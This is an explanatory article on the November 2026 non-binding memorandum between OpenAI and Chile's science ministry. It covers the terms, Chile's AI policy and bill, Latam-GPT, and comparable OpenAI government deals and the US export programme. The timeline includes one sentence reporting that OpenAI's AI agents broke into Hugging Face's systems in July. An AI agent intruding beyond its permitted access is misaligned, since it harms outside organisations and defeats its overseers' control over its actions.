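# OpenAI for Chile: the November 2026 agreement between OpenAI and the Chilean government

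## What was agreed and who the parties are

OpenAI for Chile is a partnership between the American artificial-intelligence company OpenAI and the government of Chile. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, established it by signing a three-page memorandum of understanding (MoU) in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The two sides intend to bring AI into public offices, train civil servants to use it and help Chilean startups build products with it. OpenAI said in its announcement the next day that "the MoU sets no investment or purchasing commitment" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*).

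The Santiago daily El Mercurio obtained the memorandum. Its article, which the Latin American newspaper syndicate Grupo de Diarios América republished as *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), lists four aims: better public services, civil servants who can use AI well, possible support for the science ministry's own technology, and backing for startups. The memorandum contains no minimum purchase and no promise to put infrastructure, such as a data centre, in Chile. Any purchase by a Chilean public body requires a separate agreement with OpenAI.

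The signing took place on the sidelines of a conference in California run by the news company Semafor. OpenAI credits the US Department of Commerce, which did not sign the memorandum but supports the partnership through a programme that promotes American AI abroad.

### OpenAI and its products

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that develops AI models and sells access to them. It is best known for ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes answers to questions users type or documents they upload. At the signing, Lincolao said more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao y CEO de OpenAI firman acuerdo* (2026). An official might use it to summarise a regulation or draft a letter, but would have to check the result because such models still make mistakes.

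Codex is a coding agent, a system that carries out programming tasks over many steps with little supervision. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a web form, and Codex reads the existing code, changes it, runs tests and tries again if a test fails. A ministry would use it to build and repair software, not to answer the public.

OpenAI also sells developers direct access to its models. A developer's program sends text to the model and gets text back, usually for a fee based on the amount of text. A startup can use this access to build a model into its own product, and the product's users may never see the name OpenAI. This access matters most for the part of the agreement about startups.

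All three normally run the model on computers outside the user's office, so whatever an official types or uploads goes to the supplier. Much of the later argument in Chile concerns this transfer of data.

El Mercurio lists the products under consideration as ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu (the edition for universities), Codex, advanced models, and tools for cybersecurity and health. The parties agreed to "explore" introducing these products but have not chosen any, and Grupo de Diarios América gives no prices or quantities.

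### The science ministry and Minister Lincolao

The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation signed for Chile. The ministry was created by a 2018 law and mainly handles research and innovation policy. It does not run the country's hospitals, schools or tax office.

OpenAI describes a partnership with the Government of Chile, led by the science ministry, but for now only that ministry takes part. The text mentions opportunities in health, education, research, public services and economic development, many of which fall under other ministries. CNN Chile reported that other public bodies could join later, as far as their own powers and budgets allow. A hospital authority that wanted an AI tool would therefore have to make that decision itself and find the money. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first stage is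 free and that public bodies pay if they decide to develop specific projects.

A joint committee of the ministry and OpenAI is to meet every month, set the work plan and choose which public bodies and uses come first. 24 Horas' *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica* (2026) reported that the parties want to judge the results by time saved, service quality and user satisfaction. No figures or targets for these measures have appeared yet.

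Lincolao heads the ministry in the government of President José Antonio Kast, a conservative who took office in March 2026. Chile's president appoints ministers and can dismiss them. At the time of the signing, the ministry's second-ranking official was its undersecretary, Carolina Rossi. She and Lincolao were in open conflict. On 31 October, about two weeks before the trip to San Francisco, Cooperativa's *Gobierno intervino el Ministerio de Ciencia* (2026) reported that the presidency had placed an adviser, Carolina Calvo, inside the ministry after weeks of mutual accusations and staff dismissals. On the day of the signing, the government's spokesman, Gonzalo Arenas, conceded on television that the ministry "has not worked as we expected".

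Lincolao, the minister who signed the memorandum, had a shaky position in her own government, but she told El Mercurio that the foreign ministry had "reviewed and authorised" the document. El Mostrador noted that it was her second AI agreement in a week, and she has presented it as part of a wider strategy of scientific and technological diplomacy.

### Memorandum, tender and contract

Much of the dispute over OpenAI for Chile is about what kind of document Lincolao signed. She has insisted that it is a memorandum of understanding, not a purchase tender, according to *No hay intercambio de datos* (Constanzo, 2026), published in the Chilean magazine The Clinic.

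The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what the two parties intend to do together, and it does not bind them as a contract would. If the ministry stopped coming to the monthly meetings, or if OpenAI never sent any trainers, the other side could complain but could not sue for breach of contract. The pressure to carry on is political, because a minister who has been photographed with the head of a famous company will not want to explain a year later that nothing came of it.

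A contract creates duties that a court can enforce. The supplier must provide the service, the state must pay for it, and a party that wants to leave early must follow the exit terms or pay for the breach. A careful buyer also uses the contract to settle where the supplier stores data, who may read them, whether the supplier may train models on them, and what happens to them when the contract ends. In the memorandum, the parties left such conditions to "future contracts", according to Grupo de Diarios América.

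A public tender is an open competition in which suppliers bid for a state contract. Before it buys anything, the public body must publish what it wants and how it will judge the offers. It must then consider every qualified bidder by those criteria and be able to justify its choice.

Suppose the science ministry wanted AI assistants for 500 officials. Under the memorandum, it could ask OpenAI for advice, and perhaps for training. To buy the assistants by tender, it would describe what the software has to do and invite offers. OpenAI could bid, but so could Google, or a Chilean firm that builds on another company's model. The ministry would owe money only once it signed a contract with the winner.

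Procurement laws commonly let a public body buy directly from one supplier without a tender in limited cases, such as when the purchase is very small or only one firm sells the product. The clause that El Mercurio reported requires only a separate agreement for any purchase. The minister, Lincolao, has gone further and said that any commercial relationship would go through a tender, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026). A later minister could still choose a direct purchase under the same clause, if the law allowed one.

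The agreement has no legal force, but it could still affect the market. OpenAI's representatives will meet with the ministry every month and hear what it needs, while the agreement gives potential rival bidders no such access. El Mercurio called the agreement a gateway to the Chilean state for OpenAI, which seems fair even though nobody has bought anything.

### Three terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. It loses that label when clearly better models appear, which in recent years has taken months. In a letter to El Mercurio, Lincolao described the agreement as a way to widen access to frontier models. How much Chile benefits will depend on whether access covers each new generation of models, and on what terms. The parties have not yet settled this, because they left the conditions of access, the resources and the particular uses to later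 agreements, as CNN Chile reported.

Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person. A name next to a medical diagnosis is an obvious case. A record without a name also counts if someone could still work out who it describes. For example, a neighbour may be able to recognise a patient from a file that gives an age, a small town and a rare illness. A count of all the patients in a region ordinarily identifies no one, so it is not personal data.

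Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reports that the memorandum does not authorise OpenAI to enter state databases. An official who pastes a citizen's complaint into a chatbot would still be sending personal data to its supplier, which is one reason the planned training may cover the protection of sensitive information.

The Comptroller (in Spanish the Contraloría General de la República) is the body that checks whether acts of the Chilean administration are lawful.

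### Events from the signing to early December 2026

- 16 November: Lincolao and Altman sign the memorandum in San Francisco. On the same day California sues OpenAI over alleged safety failings in its models, after an incident in July in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 17 November: OpenAI announces the partnership. Opposition politicians in Chile take the matter to the Comptroller and demand explanations about personal data and public money, as El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) reported.
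- 18 November: El Mercurio publishes its account of the text. The Comptroller's request to the ministry for information also bears this date, according to 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026).
- 19 November: Lincolao defends the agreement in public and denies that it involves any exchange of data. President Kast accepts Rossi's resignation as undersecretary, and Calvo takes over as acting undersecretary, as CNN Chile's *Carolina Calvo asumirá como subrogante* (2026) reported.
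- 20 November: News of the Comptroller's request reaches the press, among others through BioBioChile's *Acuerdo con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026). The ministry has ten working days to answer.
- In the days after Rossi's departure: Lincolao's letter appears in El Mercurio. She writes that adopting AI "cannot mean handing over Chileans' data".
- 2 December: Ten working days have passed since the date on the Comptroller's request. The actual deadline may fall somewhat later, because the period starts only when the request has completed its formal processing.
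- 5 December: There is still no public sign of an answer from the ministry, a decision by the Comptroller or a first work plan from the joint committee.

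## Chile's own AI policy before the agreement, 2021 to 2026

Chile had a national AI policy five years before Lincolao and Altman signed their memorandum. Andrés Couve, science minister under the conservative president Sebastián Piñera, presented it in 2021 at an observatory in Santiago, along with a plan of 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, as Radio Antillanca reported. The ministry had called 69 regional meetings in 2020 to discuss the policy, and citizens organised another 70, according to the state gazette, Diario Oficial (2021). The policy covers ten years and has three parts: the means for AI (skilled people, computers and data), its development and use, and its ethics and regulation.

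The first plan was less firm than its number of initiatives suggests. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* gave each initiative a status. A "recommendation" was an idea proposed by people who had helped to write the policy but not confirmed by the responsible agency. Of the 35 initiatives for developing talent, 23 were recommendations, ten were under way and two were finished. Those under way included a programming course and free e-commerce training for small firms.

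The government of Gabriel Boric, the left-wing president from March 2022 to March 2026, updated the policy in 2024, after ChatGPT and similar systems had changed what most people meant by AI. More than 300 people took part in meetings and 640 answered an online consultation. Most of the new material is about governance and ethics, with added headings on subjects such as children, the environment and cultural heritage. The decree, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025), keeps the original end date of 2031. It states that Chilean companies and public bodies made little use of AI, far less than the policy's goal required, and that reliable figures were scarce. It adds that Chile lacked high-performance computing of its own for AI.

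### The 177 actions

Boric's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, presented the updated policy and a new action plan in May 2024. The plan has 177 actions, and 14 ministries were to review their progress every six months. A hundred of the actions were due in 2026, and the ministries committed to finishing them before Boric left office, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024).

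Many of the actions have nothing to do with the later agreement, such as adding AI to the school curriculum or setting ethical rules for publishing health databases. Three groups of goals do bear on it:

- **Public offices.** The policy calls for using AI to solve problems inside the state and for better ways of buying AI systems. It also calls for ethical and transparency requirements in public purchasing, and guidelines for officials who use AI.
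- **Skills.** The finance ministry took on training in ethical AI development for different levels of the administration. The policy also proposes retraining for workers in general.
- **Startups.** The policy promises to encourage new companies that use AI and to build a community of AI entrepreneurs. The economy ministry was to offer small and medium-sized firms courses on particular uses of AI.

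Gobierno Digital's *Plan de Acción de la Estrategia de Datos del Estado* marks a finance ministry circular on the ethical use of AI in the public sector as done. The circular was due in the last quarter of 2024.

Since 2025, a programme called Do It with AI has offered free online courses in generative AI to public-sector workers and small firms, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Chile*. An arm of the business federation SOFOFA runs it with Chile's national AI centre, and three ministries support it. Google.org, the charitable arm of OpenAI's rival Google, pays for the courses, which began a year before OpenAI offered to help train Chilean officials.

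None of the ministries appears to have published a tally of how many of the hundred actions were finished by March 2026, so the new joint committee has no public baseline. If OpenAI and the science ministry propose a course for civil servants, for example, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it fills a gap or repeats a course the finance ministry has already given.

### Latam-GPT

The best-known product of these years is Latam-GPT, a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), which Chile set up after the first policy, led the work with support from the science ministry. Boric attended the launch on 10 February 2026, a month before he left office. Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026) reports that more than 30 institutions and 60 AI specialists took part, and Latin America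 Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) counts 15 other participating countries.

The developers say existing models cover Latin American places, laws and ways of speaking less well because companies train them mostly on English text. CENIA and its partners gathered more than eight terabytes of data, equivalent to millions of books. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia among the sources. The developers added artificial text on subjects where they found too little real text. Latam-GPT works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and the team plans to add indigenous languages.

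Latam-GPT is built on Llama 3.1 and has 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. The American company Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 for anyone to download. The Chilean team trained it further on the regional data, using rented Amazon computers.

This helps explain why the work cost only about $550,000, most of it from the Development Bank of Latin America, while companies spend many millions on training a large model from scratch. It also means that Latin America's own model depends on an American model and, so far, on American machines. Later versions are to run on a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile.

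CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, said Latam-GPT was an open platform on which others could build applications for local needs, and was not meant to compete with the large global models. A municipality, for example, could adapt it to answer questions about local permits. Because the model is open, a public body with suitable computers could run it in-house and keep its documents there, whereas documents uploaded to ChatGPT normally go to OpenAI's servers.

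Latam-GPT's quality is hard to judge because no independent test results seem to have appeared since its launch. The most useful test would compare its answers to questions about Latin America with those of the original Llama 3.1, to show how much the regional data added. On general tasks, Latam-GPT is almost certainly far behind the frontier models of late 2026, since its base model is more than two years old. An official who needs a coding agent or an analysis of a long report would probably get more from a commercial product. The argument for building Chilean capacity anyway is part of the later dispute over dependence on one company.

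### Language models in state purchasing

ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, has a smaller and more practical project than Latam-GPT. In December 2025 it announced that it would work with the University of Chile and the University of California, Berkeley, to develop tools based on language models. According to Marca Chile's *ChileCompra, University of Chile, and UC Berkeley expand collaboration to apply AI* (2025), the tools would help public bodies write down what they need to buy and help small and medium-sized companies find suitable tenders on Mercado Público, the state's online marketplace.

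Both are sensible places to start. If a hospital writes a poor description of the equipment it wants, it may get offers it cannot use, or only one offer. A small firm may miss a tender it could have won because nobody there has time to read hundreds of notices. More bidders should lower the prices the state pays, at least where the extra bidders are competent.

The Berkeley economist Paul Gertler leads the project with Marcelo Olivares and Raimundo Undurraga of the University of Chile. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, funds it. The three institutions had worked together on procurement for six years. The new project is to include a randomised controlled experiment, in which researchers randomly choose who gets a tool first and compare those users with the others. If both groups' tenders attract more bidders during the same months, the tool probably did not cause the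 rise.

The parties to OpenAI for Chile have said what they want to measure, but they have not yet announced a comparison group. Without one, it will be hard to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other changes, such as a new form or a quieter month.

A related Chilean project, which the OECD lists as starting in 2026, uses language models to look for breaches of purchasing rules across more than 1,100 government agencies. Human experts check less than 1% of purchasing processes, so even an imperfect system could help by pointing them to suspicious cases. If a Chilean ministry buys from OpenAI, the models could screen that purchase too.

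### The bill to regulate AI

Chile adopted a national AI policy early but still has no general AI law, while Peru passed an AI law in 2023 (Universidad de los Andes, 2026). The university, a Colombian institution that tracks AI rules, counted 716 binding rules and proposals in 23 countries and territories of Latin America and the Caribbean by July 2026.

Boric tried to change that with a bill he sent to Congress on 7 May 2024. Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024) explains the bill, which borrows much from the European Union's AI law. It takes a risk-based approach, so the duties depend on how much harm a use of AI could do. The bill would ban the most dangerous uses, allow high-risk ones under strict conditions, and leave most everyday uses largely alone. For example, a tool that tidies up an official's emails would face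 few duties, while one that helps decide who receives a state benefit would probably face many more, because a mistake could cost someone their income.

To support startups, the original bill would also give small firms priority access to AI test spaces, and the government would encourage them to take part in a technical advisory council, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos* (2024).

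The Chamber of Deputies merged the bill with an earlier proposal by its own members, approved the result and sent it to the Senate (CADE Project, *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*). The merged text had critics before the government changed. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), of the Catholic University of Chile, analysed what they called the tensions and limitations of the bill's design.

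### What the Kast government changed

Kast's government seems to have left the national policy in place. But at the end of August 2026 it was preparing an amendment to replace the entire text of the bill, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Lincolao called Boric's version "incongruent" and objected to its European emphasis on preventing risks and banning uses. She preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore, whose rules, in the government's view, encourage investment and innovation.

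Experts responded that the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected, as Corvalán (2026) reported in September in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*. Later that month, Lincolao went to Washington with a Chilean delegation that visited the White House and NASA to learn about other countries' standards and how they govern AI (Corvalán, 2026, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*). She was therefore already looking to the United States on AI policy about two months before she signed with OpenAI.

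By October, the plan was for the new version to be more flexible and have no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Lincolao said she wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels". In an interview with Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, she accepted that AI would increase unemployment and put her hopes in training. She also wanted a change of tone, "because fear paralyses". Her remarks on training fit the agreement with OpenAI well, although courses for civil servants will do little for a call-centre worker who loses a job.

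The finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress then raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft, as Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November. One objection concerned a tax break for technology firms called 100% accelerated depreciation. For example, a company that buys servers for $10 million and would normally deduct $2 million a year from its taxable profit for five years could instead deduct the whole $10 million at once. It would pay less tax in the first year and more in the later ones, and the state would have to cover the gap in the meantime.

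The government also had trouble legislating on AI and intellectual property. In July the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of an article on the subject in a large reform package. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether the article belonged in that package.

In early November the bill was still moving through the Senate. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* quotes the Senate's aim of a rule "proportional to the context and the actual impact of each technology". That wording could fit Lincolao's approach, but it could also fit a law with risk categories. If the Senate changes the text, the Chamber of Deputies will have to consider it again.

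Lincolao signed with OpenAI while the rules for using its products in government were unsettled. Chile has administrative and cybersecurity rules and a data protection law. But it lacks a common duty to evaluate and audit high-risk systems and to tell people when AI has influenced a public decision, according to *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a column in El Mostrador published five days after the signing. Individual ministries could write such duties into their contracts with OpenAI, but some might not.

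### Which parts of the plan the agreement matches

OpenAI's announcement says the partnership builds on the national policy and action plan, "which support talent development, research and responsible adoption". This is true for only some of the goals.

| Goal in the Chilean policy | What OpenAI for Chile contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Train civil servants in the ethical use of AI | Training in effective and responsible use | Close |
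| Use AI to modernise the state | An intention to explore tools for public offices | Close, but no project yet |
| Support new companies that use AI | Possible technical advice and mentoring | Partial |
| Strengthen Chilean AI research | Research named as an opportunity; possible use of ChatGPT Edu | Weak |
| Improve how the state buys AI | Terms left to future contracts | None |
| Build high-performance computing in Chile | No commitment to infrastructure in Chile | None |

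Where the agreement closely matches the policy, the policy's goals are very broad. Almost any AI company that offered courses to officials could claim to build on the policy, and Google.org could do so with more justification because its courses already exist.

The agreement is less closely linked to the policy's individual actions. The finance ministry was responsible for training the administration in ethical AI, and the economy ministry for AI courses for small firms, but neither ministry has joined OpenAI for Chile. The policy also proposes strategic alliances with countries that lead in AI, to exchange knowledge and cooperate on governance, whereas OpenAI for Chile is an agreement with a single company, though one backed by the US Department of Commerce.

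## OpenAI's agreements with governments and the US export programme, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI had been making agreements with governments for a year and a half when it signed with Chile. Most of them are part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme it started in May 2025, mainly to build data centres abroad. By late 2026 the programme also offered chatbot subscriptions, training and help for startups. Chile's agreement belongs to this newer and cheaper part.

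### From data centres to training courses

The first agreement was with the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a cluster of computers in Abu Dhabi that would use one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. OpenAI's partners are the Emirati AI company G42, the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the American technology companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The Emirates also agreed to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States.

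OpenAI said the programme would work "in coordination with the U.S. government" to help governments build "sovereign AI capability", which roughly means AI that a country can run under its own control. The company wanted ten partnerships in the first phase, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, planned to tour the Asia-Pacific region the following week to look for more.

Few governments can pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity, and many of the later agreements require much less. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2026, OpenAI launched Education for Countries, a related scheme for schools and universities. OpenAI (2026) named its first members as Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Jordan, the UAE, Trinidad and Tobago, and CRUI, the association of Italian university rectors.

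When Malta signed up in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described OpenAI for Countries as a programme built around local priorities, such as "education, workforce training, public services, startup support, or AI literacy". The description did not mention data centres, but the company is still pursuing them. Constantin reported that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the programme, has also courted Canada for data centres.

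The agreements differ most in how much anyone promised to spend:

| Agreement | Parties | Money or infrastructure | Binding force | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, May 2025 | OpenAI, G42 and other companies, with US and Emirati government backing | 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi; Emirati investment in the US | No contract terms in the announcement | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| UK, July 2025 | Sam Altman and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle | None | Not legally binding | No trials by the technology department by March 2026; a separate agreement covers 2,500 justice staff |
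| Malta, May 2026 | OpenAI and the government | A free year of ChatGPT Plus for citizens who finish a course | No contract terms in the announcement | First phase due to start in May 2026 |
| Singapore, May 2026 | OpenAI and the digital ministry | More than S$300 million; a laboratory | No contract terms in the announcement | More than 200 jobs due over several years |
| Abu Dhabi, November 2026 | OpenAI and Abu Dhabi | Four deals covering permits and investments | Unclear | Too recent to judge |
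| Chile, November 2026 | Sam Altman and the science minister, Ximena Lincolao | None | Not binding | No work plan yet |

Under Malta's agreement, citizens who take a University of Malta course on what AI can and cannot do get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, free for a year. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority handles distribution, and Maltese citizens abroad can also take part. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the Maltese state pays for the subscriptions, which would make it a large customer, or whether the company gives them away, which would make the agreement closer to a large free trial.

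OpenAI (2026) announced OpenAI for Singapore with a commitment of more than S$300 million. The money appears to be the company's own, since a Singaporean official welcomed it as an investment. OpenAI will open its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States in Singapore and create more than 200 technical jobs. Many will be for "forward-deployed engineers", who work directly with customers to fit the models to their problems. The agreement also covers tools for learning Singapore's mother-tongue languages, training for teachers, workshops for small businesses and possibly accelerator programmes for startups.

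OpenAI's agreements with Chile and Singapore cover much the same areas (public services, skills and startups), but Singapore also gets engineers and an office. Singapore has many banks and multinational companies that can buy AI services, which probably made the investment easier for OpenAI to justify.

Little is publicly known about Abu Dhabi's four deals. Constantin contrasts them with Chile's non-binding agreement, which suggests they are firmer commitments, but she does not give their terms or value.

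The education agreements have had the most time to show results, and the main evidence is OpenAI's own figures, most of which count users. In Jordan, more than a million students and 100,000 teachers have used an AI assistant called Siraj. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each, which is one or two per working day. Slovak educators said in an early survey that they saved around five hours a week, but people sometimes misjudge how much time they save.

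Estonia may produce better evidence. ChatGPT Edu reaches over 20,000 students there, and OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study how it affects their learning. The company has promised to publish the findings. It has announced no similar study for Chile.

### What the British memorandum produced

The closest precedent for OpenAI for Chile is the memorandum that Altman signed with the UK in July 2025. Both documents are non-binding, involve a single ministry, and are largely about exploring possibilities. A year later, the UK memorandum had produced very few traceable results.

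The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed for the UK, published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). After an introduction about the promise of AI, the memorandum covers three subjects: the use of AI in government and business, infrastructure, and the exchange of technical information about what models can do and how they could cause harm.

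The parties promised little in the memorandum. They "will" collaborate, identify opportunities and improve their understanding, but the specific projects are all optional. OpenAI "may" run AI skills workshops, take part in AI Growth Zones (areas where the government wants data centres) and expand its work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The last lines make the memorandum voluntary and leave future purchasing decisions open. OpenAI (2025) called the contents "non-binding commitments to explore".

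The UK text is mostly similar to the Chilean memorandum, but it has the advantage of including sections on infrastructure, though with no firm promise, and on security risks. Neither subject is among the four aims that El Mercurio found in the Chilean memorandum. Chile has a joint committee, while the UK text sets up no committee or timetable, which may help explain what happened next.

#### Tools already in use

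The British government was already using OpenAI's products when Kyle signed the memorandum. The company's models powered several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants. One of these tools, Consult, sorts the public's responses to government consultations, a job that can take officials weeks. The government had also used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that gives small businesses advice from the government's website. OpenAI listed these uses on the day it announced the signing, so they can't be results of the memorandum.

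The largest new step came three months later, when OpenAI announced in *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) that 2,500 Ministry of Justice employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations. OpenAI said an earlier pilot had saved time on writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis, but gave no figures.

At the same time, OpenAI began letting British customers store their data in the UK, starting with the Ministry of Justice. The company linked this to the memorandum's aim of expanding the UK's own AI capability. It is the most concrete concession the British can point to, but OpenAI might well have made it without the memorandum, because businesses and developers could also store data in the UK and many of them face rules about where they keep it.

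The justice agreement is the best evidence that a vague memorandum can lead to something concrete. But it is a separate agreement, with a ministry that did not sign the memorandum, and it followed its own pilot. OpenAI claimed only that it was "building on this momentum". Any expansion in Chile would probably follow a similar path, one ministry at a time.

#### No trials in the first months

In March 2026 Valliance, a British consultancy, published the answer to a freedom of information request it had made to the UK government. More than seven months after the signing, DSIT had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). Valliance's co-founder, Tarek Nseir, said the UK's problem was delivery, not ambition or spending. His firm sells AI consulting, so he has an interest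 in the government moving faster.

The answer is narrower than the headline because it covers only DSIT's trials under the memorandum. The Ministry of Justice had started using ChatGPT in the meantime. The exchange of information about security risks is hard to judge from outside because much of it would be confidential. Still, DSIT had signed the memorandum to find uses for OpenAI's models and had run no trials under it.

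#### The data centre

In September 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to the UK, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. The project was meant to run OpenAI's models on computers in the UK for customers who need their data to stay under British law. OpenAI shelved it in April 2026, blaming regulation and the cost of energy.

In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited the main Stargate UK site before announcing it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard on the planned site of a supercomputer.

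A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), gives more of the Guardian's findings. The main site was Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, north-east England. Official records showed no meeting between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. Nvidia did not meet the regional authority until February 2026, five months after the announcement. Of the £30 billion in "potential" investment that the government had advertised, £20 billion was hypothetical.

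Unnamed people who knew the project said the government had pushed the companies together in a hurry because it needed something big to announce during Trump's visit. The official records also suggest this. OpenAI's spokesperson did not say whether anyone had visited the site. The company says it is still considering Stargate UK and will go ahead when regulation and energy costs allow.

Chile has avoided this embarrassment because nobody promised it a data centre, but it could easily repeat the other one. If the joint committee's work plan names a public body, a task and a date, Chile will already have gone further than DSIT did in the first seven months of its own agreement.

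### Is Chile the first in Latin America?

After meeting Altman, Lincolao said, "We are the first Latin American country to establish this direct collaboration", according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026). The public broadcaster made a similar claim in the 24 Horas headline *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos* (2026), where *inédito* means "unprecedented".

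Argentina is the obvious reason for doubt. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for Stargate Argentina, a data-centre project that could cost up to $25 billion. President Javier Milei's government promoted the project enthusiastically, but a letter of intent is no firmer a commitment than a memorandum.

OpenAI signed that letter with a company, whereas its agreement in Chile was with a ministry. Lincolao's claim is correct if it means the first partnership that a Latin American government signed itself, which fits the word "direct", and if Argentina's government had not already signed one. Chile was not the first country in the region where OpenAI had made plans, and its plans in Argentina were far larger.

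Trinidad and Tobago also worked with OpenAI before Chile did, as part of the first group of Education for Countries in early 2026. It is an English-speaking Caribbean state that most people would not call Latin American, so Chile may still be the first government in Latin America to have a national partnership with OpenAI that covers the civil service.

### The American SI Exports Program

OpenAI says the American AI Exports Program, run by the US Department of Commerce, supports its partnership with Chile. Trump ordered the programme's creation on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, on exporting the American AI "technology stack". He gave the department 90 days to set it up, and the department launched it on the deadline, 21 October. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary, lists the parts of the stack as chips and servers, data systems,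 AI models, security software, and services such as cloud storage.

The US export programme is meant to sell chips, models and cloud services together. A government that bought a full package would get all of them from a group led by American companies, and would have less reason to buy any of them from a Chinese supplier.

#### What SI stands for

SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The U.S. Department of Commerce still used "AI" in April 2026, in *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026). It had switched to "SI" by the autumn, although the banner image file on *National SI Center* (2026), a web page from the International Trade Administration, the department's trade promotion agency, is still named "National AI Center".

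The U.S. Department of Commerce uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, although researchers normally reserve the word for a system far more capable than any human. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) applies the term to an export deal for computer chips and calls QAI, a Qatari state AI venture, a "national Super Intelligence company". The department's use of the term therefore doesn't indicate how powerful Chile's tools will be.

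#### Consortia and anchor members

American companies apply to the programme in consortia, and each consortium had to offer a package covering every layer of the stack. The department took proposals from April to the end of June 2026 and named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, the same day that Lincolao and Altman signed the memorandum (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

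OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner" of the programme. The call for proposals in the Federal Register, the US government's journal, sets rules for "anchor members" of a consortium, presumably the same role. A company cannot be an anchor member if its main place of business is abroad or it was set up under foreign law. Companies controlled by a "country of concern" are also excluded. Other foreign companies may join in lesser roles, so a Chilean software firm could take part in a package but could not anchor it.

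A company can belong to several consortia at once and play a different role in each, so the status does not make OpenAI the programme's exclusive supplier of models. Salesforce, for example, has its own package, which combines AI agents for government and business with models from Salesforce and others.

#### What the consortia get

American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from what the department calls a "menu". The chosen consortia also get priority in talks between governments, faster reviews under US export controls, and priority when the department refers projects for federal financing. *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the last benefit as prioritised access to federal credit.

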